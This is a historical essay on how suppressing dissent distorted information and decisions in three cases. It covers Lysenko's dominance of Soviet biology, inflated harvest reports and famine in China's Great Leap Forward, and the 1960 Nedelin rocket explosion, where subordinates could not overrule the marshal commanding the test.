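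Meanwhile, another famine had killed about 2 million people. In late 1946 Stalin gave Lysenko 200 grams of seed from a branching wheat, whose ears carry extra side branches. Earlier attempts to grow this wheat on farms had failed. Lysenko promised 15,000 kilograms per hectare, about twenty times the normal yield. In October 1947 he asked Stalin for protection from the geneticists, and Stalin replied that Michurin's theory was the only scientific one in biology.

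The academy met in Moscow from 31 July to 7 August 1948, and about 700 people attended. The government had just appointed 35 new full members without the usual election, and Stalin had edited Lysenko's opening speech. Some of those present still thought the party would not rule on a scientific question, and eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. One of them, the geneticist Joseph Rapoport, predicted that biologists would soon discover what genes are made of. In his closing statement, Lysenko announced that the Central Committee had examined and approved his opening speech. Three of the eight recanted immediately and four later. Rapoport refused, and the party expelled him.

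The order of events was particularly damaging because the defenders of genetics had identified themselves before they learned that the question had already been decided. Anyone who attended would have been foolish to speak frankly at the next such meeting, however open it looked. In 1950 the state held similar sessions on physiology, cytology and microbiology, and celebrated a biologist who claimed to have seen cells form from unstructured matter.

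Later that August, the minister of higher education ordered the dismissal of everyone who had actively fought Michurinist biology. Officials destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains. Popular accounts often give a figure of 3,000 biologists dismissed or imprisoned. The geneticist Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed the Soviet Academy of Sciences' commission on the history of Soviet genetics, counted 127 teachers dismissed in the autumn of 1948, including 66 professors. He put the total dismissed, demoted or removed from leading posts at "several thousands". The figure of 3,000 is consistent with that, but it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate and covers very different fates. Another estimate is that about 300 geneticists were persecuted in this way. Nobody knows exactly how many geneticists and agronomists were shot in the purge of the 1930s.

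Other scientists kept their jobs by pretending to agree. The wheat breeder Pavel Luk'yanenko, a student of Vavilov, had used genetic methods to produce a high-yielding variety that resisted rust, a fungal disease. At the session he credited the variety to Michurinist biology. Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist and president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, publicly promised to eliminate "reactionary" biology and wrote in his diary that everything was "so sad and shameful". In return, the authorities let him handle the purge of his own institutes, which lost fewer people than the universities did. These pretences saved careers and some good wheat, but they also hid from the government how few competent biologists believed its theory.

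### A correction that took until 1965

Stalin was losing patience with Lysenko by the early 1950s, when reports of Lysenko's failures had become hard to ignore. In 1952 Stalin allowed a botanical journal to publish a criticism of Lysenko's views on how species form. Stalin died the next year, and Lysenko won the support of his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, with a new set of promises.

In a 21-page memorandum sent in October 1955, scientists asked the party leadership to end Lysenko's domination of biology. Three biologists drafted it and collected the signatures. More than 300 people eventually signed, so historians call it the Letter of Three Hundred. The signatories included the physicists Lev Landau and Igor Tamm, as well as leaders of the nuclear and space programs. Physicists were harder to dismiss because the state needed them for nuclear weapons. It had dropped a planned attack on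 their theories for the same reason. Khrushchev reportedly called the letter "outrageous", but Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy in 1956.

Lysenko remained Khrushchev's personal adviser on agriculture and briefly returned as president of the agricultural academy in the early 1960s, and criticizing him was still unsafe. Genetics began to recover in places he did not control. The Academy of Sciences set up genetics laboratories inside its physics institutes in 1956 and 1957, and founded an institute of cytology and genetics in Novosibirsk. These gave dissenters a second employer, which they had lacked in the 1930s, and this helped them more than another debate would have.

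After the party removed Khrushchev in October 1964, a commission inspected Lysenko's experimental farm outside Moscow. One of his main claims was that he had bred cows there whose descendants kept giving richer milk. The inspectors found that generous feeding and the selective removal of poor animals had inflated the herd's results. In 1965 the two academies officially concluded that his work was unreliable. The farm records and people willing to read them had existed all along, but until 1964 no inspector could publish such a finding without contradicting the head of the government.

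Even then the correction was incomplete. The deputy minister who had chaired the 1948 session ran the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978. A tacit ban on criticizing Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s, and *Pravda* first printed the 1955 letter in 1989.

### How much damage it did

The damage to research is obvious but hard to measure. No genetics textbook appeared in the Soviet Union between the 1948 session and 1963. During those years, biologists elsewhere worked out the structure of DNA and founded molecular biology. Borinskaya and colleagues think the effects persist because Lysenko's followers trained several generations of biologists. Luk'yanenko's success suggests that Lysenko's control was less complete than historians once thought, at least over practical breeders who used the right vocabulary.

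Nobody has produced a reliable estimate of the harvests lost to Lysenko's methods, because Soviet farming was failing for too many other reasons. According to Merl, grain and potato yields in the 1930s were about 15% below those of the small farms that the collectives had replaced, and Merl explains this gap without relying on Lysenko's influence. The state paid only about a fifth of what grain cost to produce. Farms lost their horses faster than tractors arrived. After the poor harvest of 1936, officials collecting grain sent much of the country's specially bred seed to the flour mills. Forced collectivization and grain seizures caused the famine of 1932–1933, well before Lysenko controlled the agricultural academy. Popular accounts that blame him for millions of deaths in that famine are wrong about both the timing and the main cause.

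The Soviet Union may also have lost harvests that genetics could have provided. By Vavilov's figures, American farmers gained about a sixth of a ton per acre from hybrid maize. The Soviet Union grew about 5 million acres of maize, so the same gain would have added roughly 800,000 tons a year. That estimate is probably too high, because farmers have to obtain fresh hybrid seed every year, and a system that milled its best wheat seed into flour would have struggled to supply it.

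### Why the state backed him

Some evidence fits poorly with the common view that ideology explains Lysenko's success. Stalin did believe that organisms inherit acquired traits, and a biology in which the environment can remake any living thing suited a government that meant to remake both nature and people. But he also systematically removed references to "bourgeois science" from Lysenko's 1948 speech, which Roll-Hansen takes to mean that Stalin thought Lysenko was right in the ordinary sense and expected scientists everywhere to eventually agree. East Germany had the same official philosophy and the same Soviet pressure, yet Lysenko's biology found almost no support there.

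Patronage explains the timing better. Officials in the Ukrainian agriculture ministry had their own motives for promoting Lysenko, and newspapers repeated the officials' claims. After the war, the geneticists gained ground while they had allies in the party and lost it when the Cold War discredited those allies. None of these changes followed new evidence about wheat. Scientists themselves also contributed to Lysenko's rise. To show how much, deJong-Lambert and Krementsov include in their volume a study of Nikolai and Boris Demchinsky, whose similar cure for Russia's food shortages had earlier been rejected.

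Roll-Hansen puts more weight on the state's demand for practical results. The government built its research system so fast that institutes could not maintain the usual hiring standards. Marxist theory treated practical success as the test of truth, and scientists as well as politicians fell into wishful thinking. Vavilov's long support for Lysenko is good evidence of this. In *Why dogma into science won't go*, a review of Roll-Hansen's book on the affair, Turney doubted how far the lesson extends, because planning science may lead to policing thought only under rather special conditions. A reader of Roll-Hansen's essay objected that it did not take the labour camps into account.

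Both objections are fair, but they apply mainly to the years after 1935. Before then, hunger, an impatient government and some hopeful scientists are enough to explain why the state gambled on an untested technique. Many governments have made similar gambles and then dropped them. By 1935 vernalization had failed in the fields, and a demand for practical results should have counted against Lysenko. He survived because he had powerful patrons and because the police were arresting the people who could have explained the failure.

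## Steel targets and false grain figures in China's Great Leap Forward

The Great Leap Forward was a campaign by China's Communist Party, under Mao Zedong, to turn a farming country into an industrial power within a few years. It began in 1958 and ended in a famine that killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, most of them peasants. China's leaders had silenced most of their critics before the campaign began, whereas police in the Soviet Union arrested Lysenko's critics while his methods were already failing.

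### Removing the critics

In the spring of 1957 the party invited intellectuals to criticize it. Their criticism was harsher than the party had expected, and that summer it began the Anti-Rightist Campaign against them. The party labelled about 550,000 people "rightists", many of whom lost their jobs or were sent to labour camps. As at the Soviet biology session of 1948, the critics had identified themselves before they knew what the penalty would be.

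Wagner's *‘The Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel’, 1958–60* describes this as largely a campaign against experts. The party demoted or dismissed engineers and economists who had warned about the predictable results of its policies. It also sent away statisticians, which left fewer people to estimate the 1959 harvest (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015, *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*).

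Zhou Enlai, the premier, and Chen Yun, a senior economic planner, had argued for slower industrialization, and Zhou had debated the question with Mao in 1956. In November 1957 Mao announced in Moscow that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how Mao attacked Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun at a series of party conferences in 1958 until both confessed their mistakes. The cautious leader of Henan province, Pan Fusheng, lost his post. Ke Qingshi, an enthusiastic supporter of the Leap, won promotion to the Politburo, the party's top leadership. Chinese officials in 1958 knew exactly what Mao thought, unlike the employee in Prendergast's model, who has to guess his boss's opinion.

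### Steel by the ton

The steel drive grew out of a sensible idea. China needed steel to build railways, but the giant steelworks that Soviet advisers recommended needed railways to supply them. The metallurgy ministry therefore designed small modern ironworks that could use local ore and serve local customers. At a conference in June 1957, many engineers favoured blast furnaces of 30 to 50 cubic metres, compared with 1,500 or more for a modern furnace. Wagner thinks the plan still looks right for the conditions of the time.

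After the party dismissed the people who might have objected, steel targets and claims grew quickly. The economic plan for 1958 included 14 small and medium-sized metallurgical projects. In April the government called for 13,000 small steelworks. Officials claimed 50,000 by the end of July, 240,000 in August and 350,000 by the middle of September. By then the leadership had set a target of 10.7 million tons of steel for the year, double the output of 1957. That month Mao visited a small traditional ironworks in Anhui, was greatly impressed, and then called on the whole population to make iron and steel.

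A tonnage target counts a ton of bad iron the same as a ton of good iron. Many of the small furnaces burned coal, which left so much sulphur in the iron that no steelworks could turn it into usable steel. Anyone can weigh iron, but detecting sulphur takes a chemical test, and a local official with a quota to meet had no reason to ask for one. If nobody discovered the fault until a steelworks tried to use the iron, the official had already taken credit for the tonnage.

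The new ironworkers also lacked skill. Running a small blast furnace takes a long apprenticeship, even though the furnace looks simple, because the operator has to judge its condition by sound, smell and colour. The people who still had this skill lived mostly in the poorest and most isolated districts, where ironmaking had never stopped.

Popular accounts usually reduce all this to peasants melting iron in their backyards. Wagner separates four kinds of furnace:

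- Small modern furnaces, which the metallurgy ministry designed. They were a useful supplement to the big plants, but 13,000 was far too many, and it is uncertain how many of them ever produced much.
- Large traditional furnaces, in provinces such as Sichuan and Hunan where people knew how to run them. They supplied local users and also sent pig iron, the crude product of a blast furnace, to the larger steelworks.
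- Very small traditional furnaces, which several provincial governments promoted. They suited poor and isolated districts but burned so much charcoal that they threatened the forests.
- "Furnaces of the masses", the famous backyard furnaces, which inexperienced peasants built in huge numbers after Mao's appeal. They failed almost completely.

The backyard campaign lasted only a few months. By early December 1958 an official magazine was explaining that it had been meant to "popularize" ironmaking and that it was time for something more advanced. Wagner reads this as a way of dropping the campaign while keeping up appearances.

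In August 1959 Zhou Enlai reported that China had produced 13.69 million tons of pig iron in 1958. Modern plants made 9.5 million tons and small works about 4 million. The total left out another 4 to 5 million tons that was good only for simple farm tools. So about a quarter of the iron China made that year was unfit for steel, the campaign's main purpose.

The backyard furnace campaign took place during the autumn harvest, so Wagner (2011) seems too generous in saying, in *Background to the Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel*, that it had no major consequences. According to Fan and colleagues, about 41 million people, a fifth of the agricultural workforce, left farming between 1957 and 1958. Some 17 million of them went into iron, steel and other heavy industry in the countryside. Not all of them worked at backyard furnaces, but even a short campaign can do a lot of damage if it takes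 people away from ripe crops.

### Record harvests

On 8 June 1958, officials in Henan claimed a wheat yield of 2,015 jin per mu, or about 15 tons per hectare. (A jin is half a kilogram and a mu is a fifteenth of a hectare.) By late September the highest claim was 8,585 jin. Rice claims rose even faster, from 3,275 jin per mu in Fujian on 12 July to 60,437 in Guangdong on 5 September. The Guangdong claim, about 450 tons per hectare, would be enough grain to cover the field 8 centimetres deep. A very good rice field today yields about 10 tons per hectare. Officials called such claims "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite, and each new one made honest reports look more like failure.

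A false theory of farming helped make these claims believable. Lysenko had taught that plants of the same species do not compete with each other, and in 1958 Mao made close planting one of his official rules for agriculture. Crowded seedlings do compete for light, water and nutrients. Denser sowing raises a field's yield up to a point, but beyond that the plants shade each other, fall over and rot, and the farm wastes the extra seed.

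Local officials often faked record yields by having peasants dig up nearly ripe rice from many fields and pack it into one. An ordinary agronomist would see that plants so close together could not have grown there, but a believer in close planting would miss the fraud and take the field as proof that the method worked. The amount of grain lost to close planting is hard to estimate because farms were also losing workers and grain land.

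Fan and colleagues compared the grain harvests that 22 provinces reported for 1958 with figures that officials corrected after the famine. Every province had exaggerated. Jilin exaggerated the least, reporting 13.4% more than its real harvest. Sichuan, the most populous, reported double its real harvest. Shandong reported 50 million tons, 307.8% more than the 12.3 million it had harvested. Together the 22 provinces reported 417 million tons but had harvested about 186 million.

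The central government discounted the provinces' figures, but by too little. On 16 November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, told Mao that the national harvest was 425 million tons after allowing for exaggeration, and 375 million at worst. The true harvest was about 200 million. Tan had no good way of knowing how much to subtract. If he had cut every province's figure in half, he would have put Shandong at twice its true harvest and Jilin at little more than half.

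Tan also had nothing else to check the reports against. The state had banned private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage. The newspapers were full of claims of record harvests, known as sputniks. The national statistics bureau had no field offices and depended on local bureaus that answered to local leaders. Its director, Xue Muqiao, later wrote that he had advised provincial statisticians to report whatever would please those leaders, and to keep the real figures to themselves in case Beijing asked for them. Provincial offices may therefore have had the real figures all along.

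Belief in a huge surplus led China to plant less grain and export more. Mao suggested sowing less grain to rest the soil, and the area under grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. The 1959 harvest was about 15% smaller than the one before, yet China exported 4.16 million tons of grain that year, more than in any other year of the decade.

The false figures also increased what the state took from peasants. The state was the only legal buyer of grain, and in the mid-1950s it usually took nearly 30% of the harvest. From 1955 to 1957 it based each area's quota on a normal year's yield, but in 1958 it switched to estimates of the coming harvest. If a village grew 100 tons and its leaders reported 200, a state taking 30% of the reported harvest would take 60 tons and leave 40, while an honest report would have left 70. The state's national share never came close to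 60%, but some places fared far worse than the average. A local leader who could not deliver the grain had to either admit the lie or accuse the peasants of hiding food, and the party ran brutal campaigns to search for hidden grain.

### Working out who knew

Fan and colleagues had no direct record of which officials knew about the famine, or when, so they inferred it from what each level of government did with the grain it controlled. Beijing decided how much grain each province had to ship out. From 1958, provincial governments decided how much to sell back to villages that had run short. They also ran the granaries, so they could do this without telling Beijing. The researchers reasoned that Beijing would have taken less grain from a province it knew was starving, and that provincial officials who knew would have sold more back.

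The three economists collected figures for each province from 1954 to 1966. They measured the famine's severity by the fall in the harvest, the rise in the death rate, the number of people born each year who were still alive in 1990, and the deaths of young children that women reported in a 1988 survey. Beijing had none of these figures at the time. For each year, they tested whether the worst-hit provinces shipped out less grain, or sold back more, than the others. They allowed for lasting differences between provinces, changes that affected the whole country, population, urbanization, rainfall and the total grain the state bought.

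The table gives their results when they measured severity by the harvest. Each entry shows how much grain moved for every extra 100 tons a province's harvest fell below its 1955–1957 average.

| Year | Shipped out of the province (Beijing's decision) | Sold back to villages (the province's decision from 1958) |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 28 tons less | 22 tons more |
| 1956 | 29 tons less | 26 tons more |
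| 1958 | No clear change | 13 tons more |
| 1959 | No clear change | 15 tons more |
| 1960 | No clear change | 11 tons more |
| 1961 | 12 tons less | 5 tons more |

After severe floods in 1954 and 1956, Beijing eased its demands on the provinces that lost crops. It did not do so in 1959 and 1960, although far more people were dying. Provincial governments were already selling extra grain back to villages by 1959, and by this measure even in 1958, so they knew about the shortage at least two years before Beijing changed its shipments. But they sold back far less than the villages had lost. Zhou Feizhou (2015), in *“三年自然灾害”时期我国省级政府对灾荒的反应和救助研究*, a study of how provincial governments responded to the famine, also found that the hardest-hit provinces resold a lot of grain to their own villages while still shipping some out to "help" other provinces. The resold grain seldom reached the victims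 in time.

The results are less solid when Fan and colleagues measure severity by deaths, because some of the increases in grain sold back in 1959 and 1960 become too uncertain to rely on. Provinces with more deaths in 1959 also shipped out more grain, which the economists take as a sign of Beijing's ignorance. But shipping the grain out probably caused some of those deaths, so this result is weak evidence of what Beijing knew. The study has also long remained a working paper, and Li-An Zhou (2023), one of its three authors, still listed it as one in a CV from that November.

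### Famine without lies

Meng and colleagues explain the famine without assuming that anyone lied. They calculate that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural people had an average of 2,329 calories a day left. They put the minimum for survival at 804 calories and the requirement for heavy labour and healthy children at 1,871. People probably could not live on 804 calories a day for months, but the average was also above the requirement for heavy labour. If the countryside as a whole had enough food, people must have starved because it was badly distributed. More people died in the provinces that grew more food per person, which was not true in other years.

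The economists blame quotas that officials set in advance and could not adjust after the harvest. In their example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of food. Region A usually grows 250 tons and region B 170. After allowing for occasional bad years, the government expects 240 and 163. To give all three places about the same amount, it takes 106 tons from A and 29 from B for the city. Then both harvests fall by a fifth. Region A grows 200 tons and keeps 94, so people starve there. Region B grows 136 and keeps 107, which is just enough. The region with better farmland ends up with less food because its harvest falls by more tons while its quota stays the same.

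Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32–43% of the famine deaths. Exaggerated reports make it worse by raising the harvest that the government expects. But fixed quotas protect the government against false reports. Before the Leap, local leaders often reported too little so that they could keep more grain, and they have no reason to do this if their latest report doesn't affect the quota. The drawback is that the quota also stays the same when they truthfully report a failed harvest.

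Fan and colleagues object that the quotas had not always been rigid. After the floods of 1954, the state cut its grain purchases in Hubei province from 1.95 million tons to 1.5 million and sent in another 0.45 million. Meng and colleagues reply in effect that the relief that year was not in proportion to the losses. The table supports both claims, since Beijing responded in 1954 but made up only part of the loss. The system was sluggish in the mid-1950s and stopped responding in 1959. Politics may explain the difference, because a provincial leader could report a flood without admitting fault, but a poor harvest in a year when extraordinary harvests had been promised would be taken as a sign of disloyalty.

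Ambition also affected how much grain provincial leaders took. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with those led by alternate members. An alternate could gain much status and privilege by becoming a full member, whereas a full member had little chance of reaching the Politburo. Excess procurement was about 3% higher under alternates, and Kung and Chen attribute 16.83% of the excess death rate to political rank. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Representation and Mortality During China's Great Famine* summarizes research that found lower mortality in provinces with more local representation than in those with more links to the central government.

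Meng and colleagues, by contrast, found that political zeal explained very little of the pattern of deaths. Their measures of zeal included the size of each province's Anti-Rightist purge and how many people ate in communal dining halls. More productive provinces were, if anything, less zealous. This counts against the idea that fanatical provinces caused most of the deaths. It doesn't rule out ambition as a cause, because an official can take too much grain to get ahead without believing in the campaign.

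Li and Yang (2005), in *The Great Leap Forward*, ask why the harvest fell in the first place. They attribute 61% of the fall to moving resources from farming into industry and to taking so much grain that peasants were too hungry to work properly. In their account, the first mistake was the leadership's expectation that collective farms would be far more productive, which false reports encouraged but did not create. Their 61% is a share of lost grain, so it cannot be added to the other two percentages, which are shares of deaths. Those two shares may also overlap, since an ambitious leader could make a rigid quota worse.

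*Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2017; journal version 2022) provides the best evidence that pressure from above caused deaths. In 1958 the central government set grain yield targets for most counties based on their location. All the targets were unrealistic, but some were much higher than others. Liu and Zhou compared neighbouring counties on either side of the lines where the target changed, since these counties should otherwise be much alike. A one-standard-deviation increase in the target raised the 1960 death rate by 18 per thousand, or 1,800 more deaths that year in a county of 100,000 people.

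Some people survived the famine because the state could not measure what they grew. *社會身份與大饑荒的階層分布* (Wang and Chen, 2013) uses the archives of Yixing county in eastern China to study who suffered most. Peasants there fell ill at about three times the rate of workers and eight times the rate of officials. Peasants in the hills suffered less than others because officials could not accurately measure their varied crops on broken ground, and bad roads made it expensive to take the grain away.

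### The letter at Lushan

In July 1959 the party's leaders, some of whom already had doubts about the Leap, met at Lushan, a mountain resort in southern China. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a long letter criticizing the campaign's excesses and the widespread false reporting of yields. Mao circulated the letter, denounced Peng and removed him from his post, and the party began a new campaign against "right opportunists". A private letter was about the most deferential way Peng could have disagreed, but China had no dissent channel that would have protected him.

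Meng and colleagues name Peng as the only top leader known to have raised the possibility of famine, although Fan and colleagues note that his letter does not mention one. The state collected most of its grain around November, so officials decided what to report about the 1959 harvest within months of learning of Peng's fall. They kept claiming high yields and concealed the deaths. Fan and colleagues estimate that the famine killed about 4 million people in 1959 and 10 million in 1960. Meng and colleagues think that if the other leaders had believed Peng, the state could have taken less grain in autumn 1959 and fewer people would have died.

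In August the leadership publicly cut its figure for the 1958 harvest from 375 million tons to 250 million, which was still a quarter too high. The cut was an admission that the reports had been badly wrong, but the leadership was at the same time punishing the minister who had complained about them. Local officials had more reason to heed the punishment than the correction.

### Ignorant, or unwilling to know

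Fan and colleagues conclude, with some good arguments, that Beijing did not know about the famine until the end of 1960. A government that knew its people were starving would have been foolish to reduce the area sown with grain. It also had 16.5 million tons of food available in the granaries in 1960. Mao's support came largely from peasants, he knew that famines had helped bring down earlier dynasties, and he lost much of his influence in 1962 because of this one.

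Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, shows how much local leaders could hide. At least a million people died there between October 1959 and April 1960, while officials stopped refugees from leaving. Mao did not hear about the deaths until 24 October 1960. He then sent colleagues to investigate other regions and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw.

The weak point in the argument is that a government that knew about the famine and did nothing would have left the same shipping records as one that did not know. Fan and colleagues mention that a few local officials reported grain shortages to Beijing in 1959. Beijing told them to solve the problem themselves. Several months later they reported that it was under control, and Beijing accepted this first reassurance, although the shortages had become worse.

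Historians who have worked in the archives are harsher. Zhou Xun argues in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (2016) that the Leap's failure in agriculture was quickly evident and that the authorities deliberately ignored it. Frank Dikötter writes in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* that Mao received many reports of what was happening and still demanded more grain. He quotes Mao telling a meeting in Shanghai in March 1959 that it would be better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Other historians think Mao was speaking figuratively about cancelling some industrial projects so that the rest would have enough materials. The remark is therefore poor evidence that he accepted mass starvation, but Dikötter's case does not depend on it alone.

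The leaders probably did not know how many people were dying in early 1960, but they were largely responsible for their own ignorance. By August 1959 they knew that the harvest figures were false, had heard of hunger in several places, and had just shown everyone that critics would be punished. Meng and colleagues report that Mao and his followers were unwilling to believe accounts of low production, and that many leaders blamed any problems on lax enforcement of collective farming.

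China's leaders corrected the error quickly once they wanted to know the truth. Leaders had toured the countryside during the famine, but local officials had staged what they saw. In early 1961 Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home district in Hunan and came back convinced that the reported yields were false and the famine was widespread. A senior leader could have made the same trip in the autumn of 1959. After Liu's trip, the government cut its grain quotas, sent workers back to the farms and imported 5.8 million tons of grain, and famine deaths fell from about 10 million in 1960 to 2 million in 1961.

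## The Nedelin rocket disaster of 1960

On 24 October 1960, the day Mao heard about the deaths in Xinyang, a Soviet missile caught fire on its launch pad and killed about a hundred people. The pad was at Tyuratam, the test range in Kazakhstan that is now Baikonur. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, was sitting no more than 20 metres from the missile. Unlike China's leaders, who had false figures for their grain harvest, Nedelin knew that the missile was leaking and that its wiring had failed. At least two generals had suggested that he move away from it, but no one at the range could overrule him.

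### A missile for the anniversary

The missile was the R-16, which Mikhail Yangel's design bureau had built to replace the R-7. The R-7, designed by his rival Sergei Korolev, took more than 20 hours to prepare for launch. The R-16 could stay on its pad for a day or more because its propellants did not need to be kept extremely cold. But the fuel and the nitric acid that burned it were both poisonous and ignited as soon as they touched. The acid also corroded seals and valves.

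Khrushchev had been boasting that Soviet factories turned out missiles "like sausages", which was untrue of missiles that could reach the United States. According to the memoirs of Boris Chertok, one of Korolev's senior engineers, the R-16 was ahead of schedule for a first launch in July 1961. Nedelin then decided to launch it before 7 November 1960, the 43rd anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010), which draws on Chertok, calls Nedelin "the man who caused it".

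RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* recounts that Yangel was just as eager to impress Khrushchev, and in September he sent the first missile to the range with many technical problems unsolved. He also wanted to beat Korolev, who was developing a competing missile, the R-9. Their two bureaus were racing for the favour of the same government, although one argument for central control is that it ends dangerous races between laboratories.

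That rivalry may have affected the part of the missile that failed. Lorenzo von Matterhorn, in *The Nedelin Catastrophe*, a long forum post based mostly on Chertok, explains that infighting kept Yangel from using the country's most experienced designer of guidance systems. Yangel turned instead to Boris Konoplev, a gifted but less systematic radio engineer whose control system had undergone little testing. Yangel also did without a practice model, so the first R-16 the launch crew tried to fuel was a real one.

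The missile reached the range on 26 September. O. S. Boltenko, a Baikonur veteran, writes in an account on the website of KPI, a technical university in Kyiv, that crews tested it from morning until late evening and factory workers modified it overnight. Nedelin reported its progress to Khrushchev every day. A State Commission, the temporary body that oversaw each new Soviet missile's trials, set the launch for 23 October. Nedelin chaired the commission, and its members included Yangel, Konoplev and the chief of the test range, Major General Konstantin Gerchik, so the people judging whether the missile was ready had either built it or were waiting for it.

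### A fuelled missile that nobody could drain

Crews fuelled the missile on 23 October. The rules required everyone without a task to leave the area first, but Nedelin, Yangel and about 150 others stayed. Technicians found propellant leaking at more than 140 drops a minute. The managers judged this acceptable and assigned soldiers from a chemical unit to contain it.

That evening the crew had to burst the thin membranes that kept propellant out of the pipes leading to the engines. A control panel set off a small explosive charge at each one. A membrane could burst only once, so nobody could test it beforehand, and no instrument showed whether it had burst. Technicians therefore climbed into the dark tail of the missile to listen for each burst. They wore no gas masks, which would have muffled the sound.

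The operator sent the command to burst membranes in the second stage. The technicians heard a noise close by, saw a flash and smelled gunpowder. Because of faults in the panel's design and manufacture, the command had burst the first stage's fuel membranes instead. Minutes later, charges on the valves of a first-stage engine went off without any command. Engineers then found that the insulation on some wires had melted and that the distributor supplying the missile's electric power had failed.

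From then on, the team had only a day or two to launch the missile before the propellant ruined its seals. There was no procedure for draining it, and a drained missile would have had to go back to the factory. By Boltenko's account, the next one would take at least a month to prepare. A month from 23 October was well past the anniversary, so anyone who proposed draining the missile was also proposing to miss the deadline for Khrushchev's present.

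At least one person proposed draining the missile. Gerchik later said that his team had asked to drain it and take it off the pad, but their superiors had refused. Lorenzo von Matterhorn, following Chertok, credits a single officer, Lieutenant Colonel S. D. Titov, and says that none of the more senior people present supported him. Nedelin reportedly answered that they would modify the missile on the pad, because "The nation is waiting for us!" In another version, he shouted that a nuclear war would leave no time for such things. NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age* also describes him rejecting workers' advice to drain the missile. Most of these stories surfaced decades later, when Nedelin could not reply and survivors had reason to remember themselves as cautious. But they agree that someone made the proposal and that Nedelin refused.

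He had some reason to refuse. Draining more than 100 tons of poisonous liquid without a procedure would also have been dangerous, and a weapon that needs a month's repair whenever a launch goes wrong is not much use in a war. But this was a first test flight, about nine months ahead of the original plan. Even if repairing the missile on the pad was the right choice, people who weren't working on the repairs did not need to be there.

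### How resetting a switch lit the engine

On 24 October, engineers replaced the failed distributor and the spent valve charges while the tanks were still full. The remaining danger was in the sequencer, a device that switched on the missile's systems in the right order during flight. Like the dial on an old washing machine, it turned through a series of positions and sent power to a different part at each one. After tests, engineers had left it in the position it would reach after a launch, so someone had to turn it back to zero.

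On the way back, the sequencer passed the position that opened a valve to start the second-stage engine, a backup in case the main command failed in flight. This would have been harmless with the power off, but the crew had already connected and activated the missile's batteries, possibly because they worried about how the batteries would perform in the cold. About an hour before the accident, they had also burst the second-stage membranes, which left only one valve between the propellants and the engine. They burst the membranes one by one with a separate battery this time, because nobody trusted the panel any more. Electrical interlocks should have prevented the engine from starting on the ground, but they had been removed during earlier work.

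Boltenko writes that the State Commission itself approved the reset that afternoon, scheduling it for half an hour before launch without considering that the batteries would be live by then. The wiring diagram might have alerted someone to the danger, but by one account the only copy was with an engineer who was not allowed onto the pad, even though about 250 people were standing around the missile.

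Khrushchev's son Sergei later quoted a witness from the command bunker. Someone there asked, "So should I move PTR to zero?", referring to the sequencer by its Russian abbreviation, and someone else told him to go ahead. At 18:45 the second-stage engine fired down into the first stage. A fireball up to 120 metres across covered the pad. People who ran from it got stuck in melting tar or were trapped by the perimeter fence.

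The reset caused the fire, but the number of deaths also depended on how many people were near the missile. According to Lorenzo von Matterhorn, about 100 of them were working on it and 150 were watching. The range had built the commission a wooden viewing terrace 800 metres away. If the spectators had stayed there, the same mistake would still have destroyed the missile and killed many of the crew, but the spectators would probably have survived.

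### Nobody could order Nedelin away

Under the range's rules, nonessential people were supposed to leave before fuelling, and crews were supposed to repair only empty missiles. But nobody had the authority to stop Nedelin, who was deputy defence minister, commander of the missile forces and chairman of the commission. Gerchik was his subordinate in the army and his deputy on the commission. Lieutenant Colonel Grigoryants, who was in charge of R-16 testing, ranked lower still. He was responsible both for launching the missile and for getting people away from it, and one of Yangel's designers recalled that the crew chief was upset because Grigoryants kept rushing him.

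According to RussianSpaceWeb, Nedelin went to the terrace on 24 October to watch the launch, but after another half-hour delay he had himself driven to the pad to find out what was wrong. Witnesses said the Kremlin, possibly Khrushchev himself, telephoned him at least twice that day to ask when the missile would fly. If they were right, Nedelin was under the same pressure he was putting on everyone else. His many subordinates followed him to the pad, where Gerchik had a chair brought for him and a couch for the other officials.

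In his memoirs, Gerchik describes asking Marshal Nedelin to move away for safety (quoted from a Russian news agency in *Russia marks 50 years since horrific space launch disaster*, Smolchenko, 2010). Nedelin replied, "Am I not the officer just like the rest?" When General A. I. Sokolov, the head of a military research institute, made a similar suggestion, Nedelin called him a coward. Sokolov took offence and left for Moscow, which probably saved his life.

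These penalties were trivial beside what happened to Vavilov or Peng Dehuai. Sokolov suffered an insult, and nothing suggests that Titov suffered even that. So a program does not need terror to lose its power to stop. An ordinary chain of command can be enough if the person at the top wants to continue, and in an army the fear of looking cowardly does much of the rest. (American launch managers have also overridden their engineers under pressure, with no secret police in the background.)

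Nedelin's courage made matters worse. He took the same risk as his men but was not careful at all, although it seems reasonable to expect leaders to be more careful when they share the risks they impose. His close associates later defended his presence on the pad as dedication. Yet while he sat there, officers could not leave without deserting their commander, or clear the pad without removing him first.

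The last attempt to postpone the launch took place during a cigarette break. A few minutes before the explosion, General Aleksandr Mrykin invited Yangel to come for a smoke. Two engineers, Iosifyan and Bogomolov, went along because they hoped to talk Yangel into another delay, although Bogomolov didn't smoke. All four survived. Iosifyan was a leading specialist in electrical systems, which were failing, yet talking privately to the chief designer was apparently his best way to seek a delay.

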